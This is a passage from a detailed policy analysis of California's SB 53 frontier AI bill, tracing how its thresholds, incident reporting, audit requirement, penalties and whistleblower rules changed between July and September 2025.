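| Let officials update the threshold and the measure | Attorney General's regulations from 2027, excluding smaller developers | Adapted |

Some of the bill's omissions are easy to understand. A 2024 California law, AB 2013, already requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, although the working group wanted more than that law provides. Developers often do not know how people use their models, especially if anyone can download them, so the group had suggested collecting information about use from the companies that host or distribute the models.

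The omission of third-party verification is more serious, because the working group had built its whole approach around it. Wiener copied several of the group's principles almost word for word into the bill's findings but cut two references to verification. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments of transparency, but the corresponding finding in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. They also wrote that transparency could advance accountability, competition and public trust "as part of a trust-but-verify approach", a phrase the bill omits.

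These cuts at least made the findings consistent with the rest of the bill. They sit less well with the sponsors' press release of 9 July, in which Encode AI (2025) wrote that SB 53 would let California lead with a "trust-but-verify" approach. The privacy committee's staff noticed the gap as well. They called third-party auditing a key element of the report that was "not yet addressed in this bill", and pointed out that the RAISE Act, a similar bill that had just passed New York's legislature, required it. (The committee added an audit clause to SB 53 the following week.)

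The staff slightly overstated what the working group had asked for. An auditor that a developer hires and pays is closer to what the group considered a contractor than to an independent third party. A safe harbour for outside researchers would have been closer to the group's specific proposal. It would also have cost the state little and would not have depended on the AI auditing market, which barely existed. Wiener left it out, and neither he nor the sponsors explained why when they announced the amendments.

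The bill went directly against the report's advice only on the compute threshold. One of the bill's findings stated that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier, and only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This may have been true in July 2025, but the working group had objected that such a number goes out of date quickly. Wiener partly addressed this objection by letting the Attorney General change the definition later. For the risk from smaller developers, which the group had illustrated with the Chinese company DeepSeek, the bill only provided for the Attorney General to make a proposal to the Legislature. Imposing any duties would have required another law.

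Accounts differ on how much the bill owed to the report. Encode AI claimed in July that the amendments would "codify" the working group's recommendations. The privacy committee's staff wrote more cautiously that the bill "seeks to implement" them. After the Legislature passed a later version in September, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group, which is accurate if it means some of them. Nathan Calvin of Encode gave the most accurate description of the July text when he said that it "builds off the Working Group's insights".

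Wiener had to add a lot even to the recommendations he adopted, because the group had offered principles for legislators to consider and left the definitions to them. The group had also discussed a much wider range of harms than SB 53 covered, including scams and bias, for which the evidence was already clear. The bill dealt only with catastrophic harms, for which the group thought the evidence was still incomplete. That focus was Wiener's choice, carried over from SB 1047, and it is defensible if disclosure is meant to fill gaps in the evidence.

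Encode also claimed that the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, which describes the safety and security protocol at least as well as the report does. The working group had noted that many companies already published safety frameworks, and that developers had signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their safety practices. For those companies, the main change would have been that it became illegal to stop publishing a protocol or to ignore the one they had published.

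The report did not endorse any of this. The working group had finished it three weeks before Wiener published the new text, and its members wrote in their own capacity rather than for their universities and institutes. The report still helped Wiener politically. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState. Wiener could now point to a report with her name on it when he asked for published safety practices, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Newsom would also find it awkward to dismiss the bill as unscientific when it drew on experts he had chosen.

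## What did the Assembly privacy committee add in July?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had about a week to study Wiener's 8 July text before its hearing on 16 July. Its staff wrote a 53-page analysis in that time, which Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member, thought was probably a record. The staff had also agreed with Wiener on amendments that made the bill stricter. He accepted them in the first minute of his testimony, according to the CalMatters transcript. The 17 July version of the bill included them.

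In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) justified most of the changes by quoting the working group's report. Nearly all the changes required developers to do or disclose more. The main exception was a second condition for counting as a large developer, which was annual revenue above $100 million.

### Capability thresholds and shutdown

The 8 July text required developers to explain how they tested their models and reduced the risks they found, but not to say at what point they would consider a model dangerous. Some companies already defined such points, known as capability thresholds, and the committee's staff took two examples from the working group's report. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early warning level for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI had written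 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

The amendments required developers to state in their safety and security protocols the thresholds they used for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, how they would test for them, and what they would do if a model reached one. In the transparency report for a new model, the developer had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and how the developer had responded. Reaching a threshold for the first time also became a critical safety incident, which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days, whether or not it had released the model.

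Suppose a developer's protocol treats a model as dangerous if novices who use it complete certain laboratory tasks twice as often as novices who use only a search engine. In the protocol, the developer also promises not to release such a model until it has installed filters on questions about pathogens. If a new model reaches the threshold, the developer has 15 days to tell the Attorney General, and it must disclose the result when it releases the model. If it releases the model without the filters, it has failed to implement its own protocol, and the Attorney General can sue.

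The staff argued that thresholds show which risks a company takes seriously, and that outside experts could check the company's claims by testing models against the same thresholds. The second argument matters more because the 8 July text provided for little outside verification. But the committee did not add the safe harbour that the working group had proposed for independent researchers, so a company could still use its terms of service to bar them. Each company also chose its own thresholds and could set them so high that its models seldom reached them.

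The committee also improved the transparency report. The 8 July text had required a developer to explain its decision to release a model only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. Giving the explanation would have meant admitting to the risk, so companies had a strong reason to decide that there was none. The amended text required an explanation for every new model covered by the protocol. It also required the developer to explain why its evidence supported its conclusions, and it extended the ban on false statements to claims about following the protocol.

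The committee's shutdown provision was much weaker than SB 1047's. The amended SB 53 required a developer only to disclose, in its protocol, whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled. The staff limited the clause to those copies because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. A developer could lawfully disclose that it could not shut down even its own copies, though few companies would want to publish that.

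### Emergencies, annual reports and the harm threshold

Before the hearing, the bill would have required developers to report every critical safety incident to the Attorney General within 15 days. The staff doubted that 15 days was fast enough for an emergency, or that the Attorney General was the right person to respond to one. The amendments therefore required developers to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, of any incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They had to do this as soon as practicable and within 24 hours. They still had to report the incident to the Attorney General within 15 days.

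The staff gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. Bauer-Kahan said the right authority would depend on the danger and might be public health officials. Wiener told the committee that developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, but the text required this only when the danger was imminent. If someone stole a model's weights and there was no immediate threat to anyone, the developer could take the full 15 days.

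The staff also objected that only the Attorney General would see the incident reports. The amendments required him to produce an annual report, starting in 2027, of anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents and whistleblowers' disclosures. The staff called these reports "public summaries", although the amendments only required him to send them to the Legislature and the governor. He could also share individual incident reports with them, state agencies or the federal government. This partly met the working group's recommendation that agencies share incident reports, which Wiener had left out of the 8 July text.

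The amendments exempted the individual reports from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public could not request them. The stated reason was that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The annual report would have been hard to write well because so few companies met the definition of a large developer. Even a brief account of a serious incident might have identified the company, and readers might have learned very little from an account vague enough to protect it.

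The committee also lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but kept the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The analysis gives no reason for the lower number, which appears only in the printed text of the amendments. The change had a broad legal effect because the protocol, the transparency report and the whistleblower protections all depended on the definition, but it probably mattered less in practice. A developer that tests whether its model can help someone release a pathogen cannot predict whether the release would kill 60 people or 100.

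### Independent audits from 2030

The largest addition was a requirement for outside audits. From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have to hire an independent third-party auditor at least once a year. The auditor would answer two questions:

- Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol over the past year, and if not, where had it failed?
- Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied?

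The second question would have discouraged vague promises. If a company's protocol called only for "appropriate" testing before each release, an auditor would have had to report that they could not tell whether the company had complied.

The developer had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor had to use at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in foundation model safety. The full report stayed with the developer, which had to keep it for five years. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome. The Attorney General would include the summaries in his annual report without names, so customers would not have learned from the state which company had failed its audit unless he sued.

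The staff gave two main reasons for the audits. They compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades her own exam. They also used the working group's example of the energy companies to argue that independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis if governments had required them earlier.

Commenters on the working group's March draft had warned that AI auditing was an immature field. Auditors were few, had no agreed standards, and struggled to get access to companies' models. Critics had raised the same worry about three other California bills on AI auditing, two of them by Bauer-Kahan. The staff replied that governments should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not create them. A legal duty would guarantee auditors future customers, and the delay until 2030 would give them what the staff called a four-year runway to prepare.

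This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of auditors, and the narrow scope of the audits helps with the lack of standards. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without a settled science of AI risk. Access was also less of a problem for an auditor with a legal right to the company's records. The staff wrote that auditors could evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause they drafted covered only compliance and clarity. A developer with a weak protocol would therefore have passed, as long as the protocol was clear and the developer followed it.

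AI models could also change a lot in four years. The staff cited a projection from the *International AI Safety Report* that by 2030 some models would be trained with about 10,000 times as much computing power as models in 2023. The first audits would have come only after most of that growth.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, told the committee that her members were "heavily concerned" about the audits. She argued that, cost aside, nobody understands the technology better than its developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. Her argument has less force against an auditor who checks whether a company has kept its promises than against one who decides whether a model is safe, since the company's expertise does not make it a neutral judge of its own conduct.

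Daylami did not mention a weakness in the clause: the developer would choose and pay the auditor, the amendments did not define "independent", and the maximum penalty for an auditor who broke the rules was only $10,000. Legislators deleted the audit requirement before the bill passed.

### The comparison with New York

The staff supported the audits partly by citing New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. They called its audit requirement "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53.

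The staff's comparison was out of date because it cited an earlier print of New York's bill. Daylami correctly told the committee that the version New York had passed did not require third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* had reported in June that the audit requirement was gone, along with the whistleblower protections, which the staff also listed as current. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the version that passed required developers to review their own protocols every year.

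The mistake made SB 53 appear to be catching up with New York, when its audit clause would have taken California further than New York. The staff's other arguments for audits still stand, but their only valid example of a legislature passing an audit requirement was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Neither state's final law requires third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

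The rest of the staff's comparison with New York's RAISE Act was more useful. The staff cited that bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents when they questioned SB 53's 15-day deadline. SB 53 required transparency reports and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, and the staff found neither provision in the RAISE Act. They did not mention that, according to Hunton, the RAISE Act also required developers to put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 did not include a similar duty, though the core of SB 1047 did resemble it.

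### Three levels of penalty

The committee filled in the amounts of the fines, which Wiener had left blank. The maximum depended on whether the developer had broken the law knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, and not dangerous | $10,000 | A developer changes its protocol and, through an oversight, publishes the new version a week late |
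| Knowing but not dangerous, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | A developer deliberately leaves an embarrassing test result out of a transparency report, but the omission puts nobody at risk |
| Knowing and dangerous | $1 million for the first such violation, $10 million for later ones | A developer learns that thieves have taken a model that can help to make a biological weapon, and hides the theft from the authorities |

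A developer that committed a first, lowest-level violation would have 30 days to correct it after the Attorney General gave notice, and would pay no penalty if it did. A company that had missed a publication deadline could correct the violation by publishing the document. The Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least 60 days, and for enforcement to focus on material failures rather than paperwork errors.

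The scale sets very different penalties for honest mistakes and dangerous concealment, which seems right for a law that consists mostly of duties to publish and report. The $10 million maximum is a little misleading because it applied only to a developer that had already committed a knowing and dangerous violation. The limit for a first such violation was $1 million, which is about 1 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the new $100 million minimum and a far smaller share for the largest developers. According to the staff, New York's bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September that later amendments had cut SB 53's maximum to $1 million.

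### The vote and the costs

Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported the amended bill but urged Wiener to spend the next two months settling his differences with its opponents. She also told him to reread the governor's veto message. Wiener replied that he was committed to continuing talks with the opponents. He had already told the committee that, given the veto, he needed to make sure the governor's administration was "on board". Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, declined to vote but said she looked forward to supporting it on the floor.

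Sources differ on the vote count. Bloomberg Law and LegiScan's bill history give 9–0, but LegiScan's list of roll calls gives 10–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) also records ten votes in favour, none against and five members not voting. The 10–0 count is probably correct, since the committee's record names all ten supporters. The bill had only seven votes when the committee first called the roll, and Bauer-Kahan kept the roll open for absent members, so the 9–0 count may date from before the last member voted.

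The bill then went to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), whose staff estimated what the 17 July version would cost the state. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 financial year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, to handle incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it could not do this work within its existing budget.

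The Government Operations Agency had already estimated that the CalCompute consortium would cost $2.5 million, and planned to use contract workers because the report was due so soon. The appropriations staff thought the cost might be lower, possibly in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. They could not estimate what the University of California would spend if it ran the cluster, or what whistleblower cases would cost the Labor Commissioner and the courts. They also noticed that the bill did not make clear which state body would enforce the whistleblower protections.

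## Why does the law single out developers by revenue?

The privacy committee's July amendments gave SB 53 its first revenue test, set at $100 million a year. By 2 September the figure was $500 million, and three days later it became the line between two classes of developer. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations throughout. Legislators added the revenue test to spare start-ups the cost of complying, not because they thought richer companies built more dangerous models. The main objection is that a start-up's model could be just as dangerous.

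### From one threshold to two tiers

The 8 July text singled out developers by compute alone, and Wiener evidently expected this to exclude small companies. In his statement for the July hearing, he wrote that companies training at this scale were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

A company can spend heavily on compute without having much revenue, because investors may pay for its training runs long before it sells anything. Compute also gets cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and prices then halve, a company with $50 million to spend can cross the threshold. With a compute threshold alone, the bill would have gradually reached smaller companies without anyone amending it.

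On 17 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by also requiring annual revenue above $100 million. The committee said that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had recently referred to this figure when describing its own proposal for a transparency framework. Anthropic had published the proposal on 7 July, the day before Wiener's rewrite entered the bill. The committee's staff offered no other basis for the number. Anthropic, which expected to be regulated, had therefore suggested where regulation should start, though the threshold was low enough to include Anthropic itself.

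The staff presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts about compute. This justification is weak, because revenue is no better than compute at predicting how people will use a model, and the group also had doubts about ordinary measures of company size. The staff argued more convincingly that the test would keep "undue burdens" off smaller start-ups.

The same amendments appear to have deleted the finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured only highly resourced developers, and the signed law does not contain it. Once the bill had a revenue test, the Legislature no longer needed to claim that compute alone could separate rich companies from poor ones.

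The 2 September version kept a single class of large developer but raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. In the Assembly floor analysis, staff justified the new figure as a way to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, in almost the same sentence the committee had used for the old one. They did not explain why $100 million had been too low. The privacy committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

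On 5 September, an amendment replaced the bill's "large developer" category with two categories, "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Most of that week's amendments narrowed the bill, but this one again covered companies that the 2 September text had dropped. The committee's staff explained that the two tiers let the bill place stricter transparency duties on better-resourced companies while keeping basic duties for every frontier developer.

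Under the July text, a company that had trained one model using more than 10^26 operations had duties covering its other foundation models too, unless its protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The 5 September text limited the publication and incident-reporting duties to frontier models, meaning those above that compute threshold. The new definition dealt with two complaints that the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies had made in July, that the bill did not define a frontier model and that it made developers justify leaving models out. The whistleblower chapter stayed broader, so the employees it protects can still report catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models.

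Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a company still training its first frontier model counts as a frontier developer if it intends to cross the compute threshold. The text also seems to exclude a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model, because the company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

### Five invented developers

The table applies the four definitions to five invented companies. The first four are independent, and the fifth is a small laboratory owned by a much richer company.

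| Largest model and annual revenue | 8 July | 17 July | 2 September | 5 September and signed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations; $3 billion | Large developer | Large developer | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26 operations; $200 million | Large developer | Large developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26 operations; $20 million | Large developer | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer |
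| 5 × 10^25 operations; $50 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations; $20 million, with a parent company earning $50 billion | Large developer | Not covered | Covered only if the parent's revenue counts | Large frontier developer |

The company with $200 million in revenue went from full duties to none, and three days later it was given light ones. The bill never covers the independent company with $50 billion in revenue, because its largest model used only half the compute needed to qualify. That model would exceed the European Union AI Act's default "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25 operations.

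The fifth company shows why the final text counts affiliates' revenue. In the July amendments, the revenue test applied to "the person" who had trained the model and did not mention parent companies. Under that wording, a business with billions in revenue could have avoided the bill by training its models in a subsidiary that sold almost nothing. The floor analysis of the 2 September text mentions revenue above $500 million but does not specify whose revenue counts.

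The signed law combines the developer's revenue with that of anyone who controls it, is controlled by it or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. Revenue from any kind of business counts, so if a supermarket chain owned a frontier laboratory, the total would include its grocery sales.

An investor that does not control the developer is not an affiliate. A start-up could therefore sell a minority stake to a large technology company for $2 billion and stay in the lower tier. The law does not define control, so a court might have to decide whether a particular investment gave the investor control.

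The revenue test also counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A laboratory with plenty of investment and no sales could remain in the lower tier indefinitely. This fits badly with the law's aim, since another section describes the companies that belong in the upper tier as "well-resourced". The money a company raises from investors or spends on training would sometimes be a better measure of its resources than its sales.

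Revenue has practical advantages as a threshold. Companies already calculate it, so they can usually tell at the start of the year which tier they are in. Outsiders can also check it if a company publishes its accounts, though many private companies do not.

### What each tier has to do

The two tiers differ mainly in whether a developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk.

| Subject | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
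|---|---|---|
| Managing catastrophic risk | No published framework | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year |
| Releasing a new model | Publish seven basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Publish the same facts, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Using a model inside the company | No regular reports | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
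| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about these subjects or about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or silencing; tell covered employees their rights | The same, with an anonymous internal channel |
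| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Some accounts of the law blur this division between large developers and the rest. *California's SB 53* (2025), an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies technology policy, lists these summaries among the things every frontier developer must publish.

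Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model that can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company does not have to test for this ability, or publish the result if it does. It could not lawfully make a misleading statement about the danger, but its transparency report could describe the model as a general assistant, list its languages and give a contact address without mentioning biology.

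The state would probably hear about the model in one of two ways. An employee responsible for managing such risks might warn the Attorney General, with legal protection against retaliation. Or the model might contribute to a disaster, after which the company would have to file an incident report. If the company failed to file one, the Attorney General could penalize it only if it had broken some other law, because SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

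### Was there ever a compute cost test?

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, objected to a threshold based on compute cost rather than revenue. In a letter reprinted in the privacy committee's July analysis, it called the $100,000,000 threshold "arbitrary" and argued that such a test could cover harmless systems, miss dangerous smaller ones and fail to account for the changing price of compute.

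The versions of SB 53 from February to May had a compute cost test set at $100 million. Wiener replaced it on 8 July.

Chamber of Progress probably reused the paragraph from an earlier letter. The paragraph said the threshold decided who was eligible for "protections". That makes sense for the spring bill, in which the threshold determined whose employees had whistleblower protection. It makes little sense for the July text, which the rest of the letter discusses and cites by section number. The floor analysis reprinted the complaint in September, about two months after it went out of date.

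As the price of computing falls, a cost test allows developers to use more compute before the law covers them, while a test based on a fixed number of operations brings in developers with less money. California chose a fixed number of operations, then used revenue to exempt poorer companies from most of the requirements.

New York's legislature chose a threshold based on compute spending instead of revenue. While the state's RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision, the Future of Privacy Forum described it as applying to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that had spent $150 million on compute for a frontier model would have faced all of that bill's duties in New York, but only the duties of SB 53's lower tier in California. In July, CalChamber and its allies had warned Wiener against using a cost test as a fallback, citing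 the working group's criticism of such measures.

### Who can change the definitions?

The 2 September text still allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation. The statutory definition would apply until he did. He could have changed the numbers or replaced compute with another measure, such as a model's abilities, without a legislative vote.

CalChamber and its allies opposed this arrangement for two conflicting reasons. They objected that it gave an official without technical expertise "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who had to comply, and that he could not extend the law to small developers, however dangerous their models turned out to be. That second limit meant his authority was not unfettered. The coalition acknowledged the conflict, calling it "a tension at the heart of the bill" between the need to respond quickly to new evidence and the need for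 elected legislators to make major decisions about the law's scope.

The coalition argued more convincingly that the bill said only that the Attorney General "may" update the definition, so he could have left it unchanged for years. The committee's staff wrote that he would be required to update it. The coalition suggested that a legislative committee could review the definition every year, or that the bill could provide for future national or international tests of what models can do.

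The 5 September amendments took the power away from the Attorney General. Under the signed law, the California Department of Technology (CDT) must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, by passing another bill. CDT must consider much the same factors as the Attorney General would have. It must also follow a definition in federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

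The California Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027. If the department recommends a new definition and legislators pass it in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. A regulation from the Attorney General could have changed the definition faster, since it would not have needed a bill, a governor's signature or another round of lobbying.

The review will have to account for two opposing trends in training compute. The July committee analysis cites a projection that by 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023. As the leading models grow, training with 10^26 operations becomes a less useful sign that a developer is at the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower it. The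 September analysis gives this second trend as a reason for the reviews.

The statute's wording is closer to the first. CDT must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model two years behind the leaders might be able to help with a biological weapon and still fall outside that description. CDT can recommend criteria other than compute and revenue, including what a model can do, and this may be the only way to account for both trends.

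The law does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, so the threshold's real value will fall each year unless the Legislature raises it.

### Company size or model risk?

CalChamber, the technology trade association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued against the revenue test in a joint letter quoted in the privacy committee's September analysis. They argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because a small company can build a model as capable and dangerous as a large company's. Their example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also quoted the working group's statement that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable".

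The quotation is fair, and it is awkward for a bill that its supporters presented as putting the group's report into law. The group warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could miss important developers that happen to be small and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem because a company must also meet the compute threshold. A bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model.

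The group's conclusion was also narrower than the sentence the associations emphasised. The group cautioned against customary company measures that "do not consider the specifics of the AI industry". Revenue alone would be such a measure. Revenue combined with training compute fits that description less clearly, although the revenue part is still not specific to AI.

The associations wrongly wrote that the bill, as amended on 5 September, covered models above 10^26 operations only if a company with at least $500 million in revenue had developed them. That was true of the 2 September text, but the 5 September amendments restored some duties for developers with less revenue whose models exceeded the compute threshold. The committee's staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

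The associations' complaint also predated the revenue test. CalChamber's coalition had already complained that the 8 July text, whose only threshold was compute, regulated size instead of risk. Legislators then added a revenue threshold and raised it fivefold, partly to satisfy opponents, which made that complaint stronger. The higher threshold did help with a different complaint, from Chamber of Progress, about the burden on start-ups.

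Supporters replied that a law aimed at the largest companies should not burden small ones. In July, Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies" and would require little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary regulation.

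These arguments support the compute threshold better than they support the revenue test. Secure AI Project was defending a version of the bill that had no revenue test. It argued that only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars would reach 10^26 operations. If that was right, the revenue test was unnecessary. Anthropic's claim about smaller companies may be true in general, but a frontier developer has by definition trained, or started to train, a very large model.

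Only the cost of complying can justify the revenue test. A company has to carry out the testing, security and internal governance that its framework describes. Anthropic and its main competitors already had staff for this work, while a company with $20 million in revenue might have to hire them. A $1 million penalty would also take 5 percent of that company's annual revenue, compared with at most 0.2 percent for a large frontier developer. Still, a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to test the result for catastrophic risks. The law could also have required smaller frontier developers to state briefly what testing they had done, if any, which would have cost them little.

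The associations' alternative was a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", and Chamber of Progress proposed thresholds based on a model's capabilities and uses. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. If the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid finding out whether it was covered by not testing for them. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts.

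A law can combine the two approaches. The working group had pointed to the EU's AI Act, which uses compute as its default test but lets the regulator consider other evidence, including a model's performance on capability tests and its number of users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the compute threshold. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power to bring a particular model under the law.

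The two-tier design therefore only partly answers the objection. A company with little revenue that uses a great deal of compute must still report incidents to the state, and its risk staff have whistleblower protection. But the law does not require the company to assess the risk or show that it has done so. That requirement would follow from the associations' argument if they meant it to extend the bill rather than weaken it.

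If a developer like DeepSeek can match the leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, it falls outside both tiers, and removing the revenue test would not change that. The statutory definition of a frontier model depends entirely on compute. The committee's staff named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model in both of their analyses, but they were using the term in its ordinary sense.

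The signed law also drops the Attorney General's duty to send the Legislature a proposal if he found such a risk among smaller developers. It keeps only a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

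## What was removed or softened in the last two weeks of the session?

Legislators made many changes to SB 53 in two rounds between 29 August and 5 September 2025, including raising the revenue threshold to $500 million. On 29 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 1 to release the bill from its suspense file, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, and the committee's amendments entered the text on 2 September. The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 5 September, and that version became law.

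The first round of amendments made two changes to SB 53, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), a list of what the committee did with each bill that day. One deleted the third-party audits and the other raised the revenue threshold. The floor amendments changed far more. The privacy committee's September analysis lists the changes from both rounds together, without dates, and describes them all as a response to the bill's opponents.

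In the table, "inferred" means that the change itself is certain but its date is a deduction.

| Subject | 17 July | Signed law | Version that made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | 2 September |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | 5 September (inferred) |
| Whom the whistleblower rules protect | Employees, including contractors and advisers who work on risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | 5 September |
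| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to OES | 5 September |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | OES | 5 September |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | 5 September (inferred) |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | 5 September (inferred) |
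| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable | 5 September (inferred) |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned if material | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable | 5 September (inferred) |
| Detail in the published protocol or framework | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject | 5 September |
| Ability to shut down a model | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No disclosure | 5 September |
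| City and county rules on catastrophic risk | Allowed | Displaced | 5 September |

The inferred dates rest mainly on the Appropriations Committee's list. For many other bills, the committee described its main amendments and added "among other changes". It didn't add such a phrase for SB 53, so the changes to the audits and the threshold were probably the only substantive ones on 2 September. If so, the rest must have been made on 5 September, when the bill was last amended.

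The floor analysis of the 2 September text is a less reliable guide because staff evidently reused old material in it. They wrote that the Attorney General could seek an "unspecified" penalty, although the privacy committee had filled in the amounts in July. They also wrote that the bill required operators of computing clusters to obtain information about their customers. That sentence was almost certainly left over from a summary of SB 1047, which would have imposed this duty. The duty does not appear in the floor analysis's own list of SB 53's major provisions, in the official digests of the bill's September versions, which CalMatters reproduces, or in the signed law. Staff dropped the sentence from their analysis of the 5 September text.

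### The audits

The Appropriations Committee deleted the whole audit requirement and gave no reason in its results.

The committee considers what bills cost the state, but saving public money is an unlikely reason for deleting the audits. Developers would have paid the auditors, and the state would mainly have received short summaries. Industry opposition is a more likely reason. The California Chamber of Commerce had attacked the audits at the July hearing, and the privacy committee later listed their deletion first among the changes made for opponents. No public document identifies who asked for the deletion.

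Wiener may not have wanted the deletion. The Assembly Appropriations Committee labelled some changes "author's amendments", including those to four of Wiener's other bills, but did not use the label for SB 53. This suggests that the committee required the change before it would release the bill, but the evidence is limited because an author can privately agree to an amendment that a committee then adopts as its own.

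Without the audits, the bill again gave the Attorney General no routine way to find out whether a large developer was ignoring its framework. He can sue a developer that does, but he would need a tip from an employee, an admission by the company or a visible contradiction between its published documents.

### The penalty cap

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher figure had applied only to a developer that repeated a knowing and dangerous violation.

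The maximum penalty for less serious violations went up. The signed law replaced the three penalty levels in the July version with a single limit of $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity.

| Violation by a large developer | Maximum on 17 July | Maximum in the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a revised protocol a week late by mistake | $10,000 | $1 million |
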